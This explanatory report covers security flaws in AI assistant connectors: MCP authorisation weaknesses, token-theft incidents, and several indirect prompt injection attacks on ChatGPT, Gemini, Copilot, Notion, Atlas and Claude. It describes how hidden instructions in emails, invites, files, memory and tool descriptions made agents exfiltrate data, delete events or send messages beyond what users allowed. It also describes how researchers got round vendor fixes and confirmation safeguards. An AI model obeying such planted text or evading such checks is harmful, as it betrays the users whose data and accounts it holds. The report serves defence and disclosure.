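It is debatable whether accepting an unfamiliar address is a flaw. Open registration lets a server work with assistants that are new to it, and a legitimate web-based assistant also needs an internet address to receive its code. The server often can't distinguish that address from an attacker's. That leaves the consent page as the main protection, but 72 of the 119 servers did not show the redirect address there. Someone in Ruth's position would see only the name of an app she uses and a request that looks routine. If the page showed the address, she might notice that it belonged to somebody else.

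Servers with optional PKCE accept a login that has no challenge, or one that uses the "plain" method. The plain method skips the SHA-256 step and uses the verifier itself as the challenge, so anyone who sees the login link has the secret. One server for editing documents and projects accepted both a substituted redirect address and a login without PKCE. Zhou and colleagues present this combination as a route to account takeover, but requiring PKCE would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because an attacker who writes the whole login link could include their own challenge. PKCE is more useful when Ruth's own assistant starts the login and the code leaks on its way back.

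The routing flaw affects servers with a second login. While Ruth logs in to the underlying service, the MCP server has to keep track of the address to send her to afterwards. Of the 81 servers with a second login, 40 put this address in the state value, which passes through the user's browser. Seven of those didn't check whether it had been changed when it came back. An attacker could take a genuine login link, replace the address inside the state value and send the link to a victim. The victim would log in at the real service, and the MCP server would then forward the result to the attacker. The researchers found this in a server that manages databases. They recommend keeping the address on the server and putting only a random reference to it in the state value.

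A malicious MCP server can also use the login to attack the client. During discovery, the client fetches addresses that the server supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such an address may point inside the private network of the company running the client, for example to a page that issues cloud credentials. The server can also supply a login address that contains code, which the client might run on the user's computer if it doesn't check the address first. The guide requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for logins and never to open them through a command shell.

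### Servers that lose track of who is asking

Suppose Ruth's task list has no MCP server of its own, so she connects to it through another company's server. MCP's documentation calls this intermediary a *proxy server*. It uses one client identifier with the task provider for every customer and assistant. After Ruth approves the connection once, the provider stores a cookie in her browser and skips the consent page the next time a request from that browser uses the same identifier.

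An attacker can exploit this by registering their own client with the proxy and sending Ruth a link. When she clicks it, her browser goes to the task provider, which recognises the proxy's identifier and the cookie and does not ask her to approve anything. The provider sends a code to the proxy, which exchanges it for a token. The proxy then issues its own code to the attacker's client, which requested the login. The attacker can now use the proxy's tools as Ruth.

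This makes the proxy a confused deputy. The attack requires a shared identifier, open registration, remembered consent and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent itself. The last is the easiest for the proxy's operator to fix. Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to ask Ruth about each new client before sending her to the provider, on a page that names the client, lists the permissions and shows the redirect address. The proxy must wait for her approval before it sets the cookie that lets the login continue, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the page. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described the attack in June 2025.

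The standard forbids *token passthrough*, in which a server forwards the assistant's token to the underlying service. It usually begins when the server accepts a token without checking that the token was issued for that server. Anyone who has stolen a token meant for another service can then use the server to extract data. The underlying service may also log the requests as coming from the wrong program, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

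The ban works only if the server can tell which tokens were issued for it. Model Context Protocol notes that a token can be bound to one server only when the authorisation server supports it.

A server can also handle the login correctly but fail to check who sends later tool calls. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this *caller identity confusion*. After one successful login, the server keeps its access to the underlying service and uses it for every later call. If Ruth has authorised such a server and another program can reach it, that program can read her data without stealing a token.

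Huang and colleagues describe three ways MCP servers handle authorisation. Some check nothing. Many check once, store the result and reuse it for all callers. A smaller number tie the permission to a particular caller and ask again when a new one appears. To find vulnerable servers, the researchers built a program that locates where in a server's code a tool call leads to a sensitive operation, then looks for an authorisation check before that operation. If stored permissions make it unclear whether the check protects the operation, the program runs the tool call to see whether it succeeds.

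The program judged 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) insecure. Among servers made for software developers, the figure was 52%. The researchers also examined 87 popular open-source MCP projects and found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other people had already reported two of these. The developers of a third had fixed the problem in their latest release, and the other five were still going through disclosure.

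The 46.4% are servers whose code lacks a check, and how dangerous that is depends on who can reach them. If a local server accepts calls only from the assistant that started it, storing Ruth's permission there does little harm. The same code running on a network port could serve other programs on her computer or, if the port is open to the internet, strangers. MCP's security guide therefore recommends that local servers communicate with the assistant through a direct channel between the two programs.

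MCP servers can make the same mistake with the references they now issue to remember something between calls, such as the ID of a shopping cart. If a server treats anyone with a reference as its owner, an attacker who obtains or guesses one can read or change another user's data. The guide says not to accept a reference as proof of identity and recommends linking each one to the user who received it.

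### When the company in the middle is the weak point

Asana, which makes a task manager, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025. On June 4 it found a bug that could have let the server's users see data from other organisations. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana as saying that the bug was not the result of a hack. Ordinary users could have seen another organisation's data just by asking their assistant a question.

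The data could have included task details, project information, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with a user of the MCP server, so the estimate probably counts the customers who were exposed. There was no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

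Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and reset every connection, so users had to reconnect by hand. The server was down from June 5 through June 17, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). In the same item, commentator Lee Neely attributed the flaw to incomplete access control. Asana also asked customers to delete any data they had retrieved that belonged to others. Customers could have had their data exposed even if they had chosen a trustworthy assistant and read the consent page carefully.

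Two months later, attackers used stolen tokens on a much larger scale. Many businesses had connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to their customer records in Salesforce. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that they then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers.

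From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used these tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. A company could therefore lose control of systems it had never connected to Drift if someone had once pasted a key into a support case. On August 9, the attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

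CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true total may well lie between these two numbers.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on August 20. Google later revoked the email tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were valid, and Salesforce had answered the requests made with them.

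Attackers used a similar route in 2026 through Context.ai, a small company that makes AI office software. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware that infected Context.ai around February. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had used Context.ai with a work Google account. The attackers used Context.ai's access to take over that account, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026), and then reached Vercel's internal systems through it.

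They obtained the kind of settings that often include passwords and keys, for a reportedly limited group of customer projects. Vercel said the wider compromise of the app might have affected hundreds of users across many organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).

Drift's and Vercel's customers could have connected fewer services, granted narrower permissions and removed connections they no longer used. Ruth can take the same precautions. Better instructions for a model would not have stopped these thefts, and they would not protect Ruth from similar ones.

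### How MCP's rules changed

A login seemed less necessary when MCP mainly connected assistants to programs on the same computer. The rules for remote servers came later and changed quickly.

| Revision | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | None required for remote servers |
| March 26, 2025 | Adopts OAuth 2.1, requires clients to use PKCE and recommends open registration |
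| June 18, 2025 | Requires servers to name their authorisation server and reject tokens meant for other servers |
| November 25, 2025 | Prefers clients that identify themselves with a published file, and keeps open registration as a fallback |
| July 28, 2026 | Deprecates open registration and requires clients to check which authorisation server replied, if the response identifies it |

Zhou and colleagues trace the first four revisions and think this pace explains some of the flaws they found. Many developers seem to have built just enough of the login for assistants to connect and left out checks that make no visible difference when everything works.

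Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) tells developers not to adopt open registration in new software, but existing servers can keep using it. The same revision introduced a policy that keeps deprecated features in the standard for at least twelve months, so open registration should remain until at least late July 2027.

The preferred replacement is a file in which an assistant's vendor publishes its client's name and permitted redirect addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorisation server to reject a login whose redirect address is not in the file. An attacker can therefore no longer combine a well-known assistant's identity with their own internet address. According to Parecki (2025), who helped develop the method, trusting the vendor's domain means trusting the client.

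The attacker can still buy a domain and publish a file there with a convincing name. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these files, an open server may accept any client with a secure web address, while a protected one may accept only clients on an approved list. A server that accepts any client relies on the user to notice an unfamiliar domain.

Desktop assistants are also vulnerable because their redirect address points to the user's own computer, and the published file cannot prove which program there is waiting for the code. A malicious program already running on the computer could present the real assistant's file and collect the code, and the consent page would show the real assistant's name. Authorisation servers must display the host name of the redirect address, and the standard recommends an extra warning when the address is local. Legitimate desktop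 assistants would trigger the same warning, so users may learn to ignore it.

The method is not yet a finished internet standard. A new draft of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) came out on July 6, three weeks before the MCP revision, but the revision still refers to the first version.

The new check on which server replied is meant to stop a *mix-up attack*. An assistant uses many authorisation servers, and a malicious one may trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant sends the malicious server the verifier along with the code. Under the 2026 rules, the assistant records which authorisation server it is using and compares this with the name in the response. But the Model Context Protocol only recommends that authorisation servers include their name. If an honest server neither includes its name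 nor advertises that it does so, the assistant goes ahead without this protection. The standard's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

The rules on PKCE have a similar gap between clients and servers. A client must stop if the authorisation server does not advertise PKCE support, but attackers write their own requests and can ignore rules for clients. The server therefore has to reject logins that lack a proper challenge. Zhou and colleagues recommend that every authorisation server do this and refuse PKCE's plain method.

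Authorisation as a whole also remains optional in MCP, so a server that offers its tools to anyone on the internet can still comply with the standard. Many of the 3,233 servers without authentication may have complied. Optional authorisation makes sense for a public weather service, but the same rule applies to servers that hold customer records.

Asana has since replaced the server that exposed its customers' data. The new one requires developers to register their assistants in advance, and its tokens do not work with Asana's ordinary programming interface. It does not offer scopes, though. According to Asana, each authorisation covers every tool on the server, including any the company adds later, limited only by the user's own permissions in Asana.

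## How can an email, invite or document take control of an assistant?

The attackers in the previous section could reach Ruth's data only by interfering with a login or breaking into a company that stored her token. The false caterer needs only her email address. An invitation, a shared page or a PDF can work the same way as the caterer's email.

### The four stages

An indirect prompt injection against a connected assistant usually has four stages. First, a stranger gets text into something the assistant will read. Second, the user later makes an ordinary request. Third, the model follows the stranger's text while working on that request. Fourth, a tool changes something or sends data out.

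Attackers can often get text to an assistant easily, because inboxes and calendars accept messages from other people. Help Net Security's *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point saw more than 118,000 emails with malicious calendar invitations in September 2026 and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. The senders targeted people rather than assistants, and several large campaigns led to fake Microsoft login pages, but an assistant that reads the calendar would read these invitations too. Even if a security program quarantines the email, the event may still appear on the calendar, because email and calendars use different protocols.

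The user may never notice the text. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware on attacks against ChatGPT, lists several ways to hide it, including white letters on a white background, tiny type and placement in the footer of a long thread. The model receives the passage as plain text, so colour and size make no difference.

The planted text does nothing until the assistant reads it, which may be days later, when Ruth asks what is on her calendar or asks for a summary of her unread mail. Researchers call many of these attacks "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the message or click a link. Most still depend on the victim asking the assistant for something, though plugins that respond to events are an exception.

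When the model reads the stranger's text alongside Ruth's request, the attack is more likely to work if the text looks like part of the job. When Cato AI Labs tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026, the assistant rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The success rate of these attacks varies a lot between models and products.

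When the model follows the text, the last stage can look like normal use, because the software runs the tool calls with Ruth's credentials and the assistant may still give her the summary she asked for.

### The lethal trifecta, and harm without theft

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Simon Willison warns against giving one assistant access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, one of the people who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, calls this combination the *lethal trifecta*. Ruth's assistant has all three because it can search her mail, read the caterer's message and send a reply.

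An attacker needs all three parts to steal data. If the assistant had no private data, there would be nothing to steal. If it read only text that Ruth wrote, the caterer couldn't instruct it. If it couldn't send anything out, it might collect her messages, but the caterer would never see them. Willison considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest part to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. An email assistant that can't read private mail, or can't read what other people write, can do little.

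Other kinds of harm don't require any information to leave the user's account. In 2023 Johann Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through Expedia's plugin while the user was only browsing. That wasted a little time, but Rehberger pointed out that a page could as easily have ordered groceries through a shopping plugin. In 2025, researchers at the security company SafeBreach put instructions in the subject lines of Google Calendar invitations. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* reports that Gemini deleted events when users asked about their schedule.

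The security company Zenity demonstrated a more elaborate example at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Its researchers asked the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, to sign up for a newsletter. The agent followed instructions hidden in the sign-up page, opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and sent the same message to every contact. The message invited the contacts to sign up too, so the attack could spread through anyone who asked an agent to do it for them.

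In a separate test, Atlas added a shipping address to an Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the tablet, and Rufus did. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* adds that Zenity found that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products it tested. Zenity told OpenAI about the problems in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened those protections.

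All the harms below begin with text from a stranger, but only theft requires the other two parts of the trifecta.

| Harm | Must the assistant read private data? | Must data get out to the attacker? | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing emails, files or meeting details | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Notion |
| Deleting calendar events | No | No | Gemini |
| Opening windows or switching on a boiler | No | No | Gemini |
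| Sending a message to every contact | No | No | Atlas |
| Filling a shopping cart | No | No | Atlas |
| Saving a false fact in the assistant's memory | No | No | Gemini |

Sending messages to all of someone's contacts requires a tool that communicates with the outside world, but the attacker writes the message and does not have to learn anything from the account.

The trifecta is therefore a good test for data theft but too narrow a test for safety in general. An assistant that reads strangers' text and can delete events puts Ruth's calendar at risk, even if it has no way to send data out. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and affect its behavior or the accuracy of its answers.

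### How data gets out

Researchers have more often used web links than email to send data out. A web address can contain extra text, and whoever runs the site can read the full address in the server's log. If an assistant adds a sentence from Ruth's mail to an address and then opens that address, the site's owner can read the sentence.

In Rehberger's attack of May 2023, ChatGPT read a web page through a browsing plugin called WebPilot. Instructions on the page made the model use Zapier's plugin to fetch the user's latest email from Gmail and summarise it in 20 words. The model then added the summary to a web address that Rehberger controlled and opened the resulting address through WebPilot, as Willison describes in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*.

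*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, points out that an attacker can place the instructions on a web page without owning it. Controlling some of the page's data is enough, so a person who leaves a comment could do it. Neither plugin was malicious, and the user had chosen to install both. Zapier promptly added a confirmation step that the model could not complete alone, and Rehberger hoped that OpenAI would provide a general solution.

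More than two years later, Notion's search tool offered a similar way to get data out. In September 2025, Notion released version 3.0, with agents that could carry out tasks across a workspace. Within a day or so, Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity published an attack on it. The attack used a PDF disguised as a customer feedback report, with instructions in white text on a white background. When a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent read a list of clients, including their names, companies and annual revenue.

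The agent then put this information into a web address and passed it to the search tool, which accepted complete addresses as well as search terms. The attacker's server could record the request. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, then a recent model. In *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, Willison suggested that Notion could block this route for now by stopping the search tool from accepting addresses.

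Notion replied on September 22. According to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025), it improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files, and began asking users to approve suspicious links and links the model had written. It also let administrators turn off the agents' web access. Notion now keeps complete records of what an agent does and lets administrators require permission before it visits a website. It compares these measures to filters for phishing email and says that no system protects against every attack. The detector is meant to keep the model from following hidden instructions, and the link controls can still prevent a theft if the detector fails.

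The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that researchers at Miggo Security had attacked Gemini by sending a target a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. The attack needed no web link. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer.

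In many workplace calendars, the attacker could open the new event. The attack therefore used the calendar to reach the assistant, obtain private data and send it out. A user who had connected only a calendar, and never allowed the assistant to send email or open web pages, could still have lost private information. Google fixed the problem after Miggo reported it.

Vendors often restrict outgoing requests to a list of approved addresses, but these lists can include unsafe ones. Salesforce's list, for example, included a domain whose registration had expired. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received customer data from Salesforce's AI agent. Salesforce then corrected the list and added a stricter check on the links that its agent could create.

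Even an address controlled by a company the user trusts can be risky. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could contact Anthropic's file-upload service. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that injected instructions could make the agent upload a user's files there with the attacker's access key, which put the files in the attacker's account. The upload would probably not have looked suspicious to anyone watching the network, because it went to Anthropic.

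Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different kind of gap, which Willison described in May 2026. The agent could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and the email could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened it, the email program requested those images, and the request could send private data to the servers even though the email had gone only to the user.

### Why one new connector can add eight paths

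Ruth's assistant can read text from strangers in four of her services and has at least three ways to send data out.

| Ruth's service | How a stranger's text gets in | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Someone sends her a message | The assistant sends an email |
| Shared calendar | Someone sends an invitation | The assistant creates an event that others can see |
| Notes app | Someone edits a shared page, or she clips a web page | Not counted |
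| Task list | Her routine copies the subject line of a starred email | Not counted separately |
| Automation service | Counted under the task list | Her routine posts a completed task to the team chat |

The assistant could use the last exit by adding a task that contains private data and then marking it complete. The routine would post the task to the team chat without asking Ruth, as she set it up to do. This would only benefit an attacker who could read that chat, perhaps a contractor or someone who had broken into a colleague's account.

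Text from any of the four sources could make the assistant send data through any of the three exits, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 paths. This count is conservative, because an edit to a shared page in the notes app could also carry data to the people who can open that page, and many assistants can open web links even if the user has connected nothing.

Suppose Ruth now connects a messaging app in which strangers can write to her and the assistant can reply. She then has five sources and four exits, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 paths. This one connector has added eight paths. Three lead from the messaging app to her old exits, four lead from her old sources to the messaging app, and one begins and ends in the messaging app.

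In general, an assistant with *m* sources and *n* exits has *mn* paths from a source to an exit. Adding a connector that is both a source and an exit creates *m* + *n* + 1 new paths, for a total of (*m* + 1)(*n* + 1). The more services a user has already connected, the more paths the next one adds.

Seven of Ruth's eight new paths also involve a service that she connected earlier. A vendor that examined only the messaging connector could miss all seven. Willison made a related point about Notion, which also supported connections to GitHub, Gmail and the project-management tool Jira. Any of these might have created another way for data to leave, and Notion left users to decide which to connect, though they were unlikely to understand the danger.

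Each path in this count is only a possible route for an attack. The vendor may block it, the model may ignore the text, or the attack may depend on something Ruth rarely does, such as starring an email from a stranger. The count doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and it leaves out harms such as deletion, which don't require sending data out. It is still a reason to remove unused connectors. If Ruth disconnected the messaging app, all eight paths would disappear.

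Radware similarly concludes that attackers can use services connected to ChatGPT, such as Outlook, Google Drive, Slack, Teams and GitHub, both to steal data and to plant instructions. Its demonstrations focused on Gmail.

### Attacks that return after a fix

In ShadowLeak, the first attack Radware found, an email with nearly invisible text made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches many sources to write a report, send out data from the user's Gmail account. Radware told OpenAI about the vulnerability on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

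OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding text to web addresses, even when instructed to, which should have prevented it from putting private data into a link. Radware got around this rule with an attack it named ZombieAgent, in which the attacker supplies a complete set of links in advance. ChatGPT opened the links exactly as written, choosing ones that spelled out the data one character at a time.

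The attack could begin with an email or with a file the user gave to ChatGPT. It could reach connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, as well as the user's chat history. The data left through OpenAI's servers, and *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* notes that users' machines therefore showed no sign of a breach. A company that monitored only its employees' computers would have missed the theft.

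Radware also showed how the attack could spread. The injected instructions made ChatGPT collect email addresses from the user's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same instructions to each address. Any recipient who had connected an inbox to ChatGPT could become a victim too.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* describes the fix as a restriction on opening links from emails.

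Seven months later, the security researcher Ayush Paul used a similar method against Claude. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, which kept Claude from putting data it had just collected into an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a long chain of links, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer from its memory by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic said it had already found the problem, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

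### Instructions that stay in memory

Most injections last only for the conversation in which the assistant reads them. *Memory*, a feature that stores information from one conversation for use in later ones, can make them last much longer. ChatGPT can add, change and delete its stored memories, and the feature is on by default.

In another part of the ZombieAgent research, Radware hid instructions in a file that the user shared with ChatGPT once. These instructions made ChatGPT save two rules. The first was to look for an email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to carry out the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT performed the attacker's task before answering, even in a new chat.

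Deleting the file would not have helped, because the rules were already in ChatGPT's memory. The attacker could presumably have changed the task by sending another email with the expected subject line.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger and prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connector, and from opening an attacker's links from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read the saved rule first and then use Gmail to fetch the email with the links. The researchers also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving the account.

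Gemini had a similar weakness. After the calendar attacks of 2025, Google blocked injected instructions that waited for the user's next reply and then started a tool. Or Yair of SafeBreach found a way around this block through phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the attack can start from any app that can put a stranger's text into a notification, such as WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or a text messaging app.

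Yair inferred from testing that Google's safeguard compared a user's "Yes" with what Gemini had just asked. The attack therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a way the user would not understand or hear, such as in a foreign language or in the text of a link, which the voice assistant did not read aloud. Gemini then asked something harmless, such as whether the user was still there. When the user answered that question, the safeguard treated the answer as permission.

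With this method, Yair could open connected windows, control lights and a boiler, and open web links that revealed the user's approximate location. In one demonstration, the phone joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video. The researchers had set that test phone to send requests for a trusted web address to their own local server, so they did not show that they could take over the real site.

Gemini also saved a false name for the user. This memory is shared across the user's Google account, so a notification on a phone could affect Gemini on the user's computer or smart speaker. Yair also scheduled a daily task for Gemini to read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. The calendar attacks had not produced either of these lasting changes.

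Some of the attacks used only the tool that read the notifications. For instance, Gemini could announce a false message from the user's manager asking for documents, and a user who was driving would have little chance to check it. The attacker did not need to know a contact's name, because the injected text could include an instruction to use a sender from the real notifications.

SafeBreach reported its findings to Google on August 17, 2025. Google confirmed on November 14 that it had mitigated the attacks by improving the classifier that screens content for injected instructions. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside research. The feature exists only on Android, and users can turn off Gemini's access to their notifications.

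### New cases since August 2026

In September 2026 Check Point reported a way for data to pass between ChatGPT users through OpenAI's own systems. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated environment for each user. These environments could not contact one another, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that code in one user's environment could leave text on this service, where code in another user's environment could read it.

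The attack could start from a shared conversation or a custom GPT. It made ChatGPT collect more instructions from the internal service, read the victim's connected Gmail account and leave the results on the service for the attacker. ChatGPT still answered the victim's visible question. According to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, the only sign of the attack was a small label saying that ChatGPT had used Gmail. OpenAI took the internal service out of use.

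A month later, Salt Labs reported an attack on Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. Manus could recognise some malicious instructions in an email and warn its owner. The researchers encoded their instructions in an unusual way, so Manus had to decode them to read them. While decoding them, it ran the text as code on its server, and it warned the owner only afterwards. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the code was a harmless test, and the flaw now has a fix.

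The newest case is ReLeak, an attack that Cato AI Labs published on December 3, 2026. It starts with an email to someone who uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. The recipient does not have to open it, since Copilot may read it while handling a normal request. The attack could reach any email, document or other data that the user's permissions allowed Copilot to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes three separate ways the data could get out.

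| Exit | How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | Copilot ran code that got around the limits on its network access | September 17 |
| Generated document | Copilot created a file with a link in it, which a Microsoft background service then opened | November 11 |
| Image | Copilot put data in the address of an image, which Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched | November 15 |

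Any one exit was enough for a theft, so closing one or two would not have stopped the attack. In the first two months after the September fix, an attacker could still have used an image. Cato knew of no customers affected by the attacks.

EchoLeak, an earlier attack by most of the same researchers, also began with an email to a Copilot user. Cato Networks (2025) called it the first known zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. EchoLeak sent data out in the address of an image that the user's browser loaded. Microsoft then restricted which images the browser could load, but the restriction did not cover Microsoft's own services, which ReLeak used instead.

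OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have each fixed an attack of this kind and later had to fix a similar one. ZombieAgent followed ShadowLeak, the notification attack followed the calendar invitations, and ReLeak followed EchoLeak. The fixes closed particular routes for getting data out or blocked particular forms of injected text, and researchers found others. Each fix forced attackers to find a new method, but it is little evidence that the assistant will resist the next variant.

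### Attacks found in use

Researchers discovered all the attacks described above, and demonstrations have become frequent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. There is much less evidence of attackers using indirect prompt injection, though that evidence grew during the year.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

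The evidence closest to Ruth's situation comes from the email security company Barracuda, which described a phishing campaign on October 7. Each email carried a password-protected attachment aimed at the human recipient and hidden instructions aimed at an assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent. The email Barracuda analysed also appeared to come from the recipient's own address, which helped it look like internal mail.

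Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Another of Barracuda's examples was an invoice with hidden text telling an assistant to add a false priority item about new payment details for a supplier. Both tricks rely on a person to act on the assistant's summary, so disconnecting every tool that can send data or money would not prevent them.

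Later in October, the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious instruction file in the downloads folder on a customer's computer. The file had a name that coding agents recognise as a source of instructions. Its text looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and steal session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a service. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They suspect a website put the file there but could not confirm it.

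Forever Security reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers see no bug for the companies to fix, since the agents are supposed to follow such files. The case involved a coding agent and a local file, so it shows that attackers are trying the method but not that they have succeeded against connected mail or calendars. Barracuda's findings do not include a confirmed theft of that kind either.

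Attackers may have little reason to target assistants while older methods work. The people behind the 740,000 malicious invitations relied on deceiving humans directly. However, the campaign that Barracuda found suggests that adding hidden text for an assistant to an email or invitation takes almost no effort, and more people now have assistants worth attacking. In a consumer report by the security company Menlo, quoted by TechRadar, 36% had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to their calendars.

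The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence here than it would be for burglaries or stolen passwords, because victims may not notice the attack. In several of the demonstrations, the data left through the vendor's own servers, the requests used valid credentials, and the user received a normal answer. If the false caterer had succeeded against Ruth, she might have noticed only an email about catering.

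## Can the tools be trusted, and do they stay as approved?

The model reads text written by each connector's maker, as well as text from strangers like the false caterer. Ruth chose her connectors herself, but she approved them without seeing most of what their makers wrote, and the makers can change that text later.

### Why a description works as an instruction

The model reads a tool's description before calling the tool, and developers write descriptions partly as instructions to the model. A legitimate file tool's description might include an instruction to use a different tool for text files. The format doesn't distinguish useful instructions like this from an instruction to copy private files into the next call.

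*Tool poisoning* means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description or output. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, includes cases where a poisoned description makes the model misuse other, legitimate tools, so the model may cause harm without calling the poisoned tool. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that attackers can also hide instructions in the schema notes that explain each input, which the model reads while filling in a call.

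Users rarely see any of this. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some clients show tool descriptions on a settings page during setup but not when the tool runs. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline showed a call's inputs when asking for approval, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values, so stolen data could be out of view.

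A tool can also interfere with the use of another tool. It can imitate a trusted tool's name and description so that the model picks the imitation. Its description can also tell the model how to use another tool. For example, a weather tool's description could tell the model to add an extra recipient to every email. The email company would receive valid calls, with no sign of the description that caused them.

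In a *malicious update*, often called a "rug pull", a tool works as described until people have approved it, and then its maker changes the description or the program. Someone who takes over the maker's account could do the same. If the server runs on the maker's machines, users don't need to install the update, and the assistant may fetch the new description the next time it connects.

### What the first ChatGPT plugins could do

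In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) gave the first systematic account of these problems. They collected 268 plugins from ChatGPT's store on June 6, 2023, along with a few later ones, and read the files that described each plugin and its functions. When a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed and tested it.

From this work they built a taxonomy with 16 attacker goals, grouped by whether the attack is between plugins and users, plugins and the platform, or two plugins. These are some of the goals, with the number of plugins that showed the capability each one requires.

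| Attacker's goal | Attack is between | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate users | Plugin and user | 37 |
| Collect users' data | Plugin and user | 35 |
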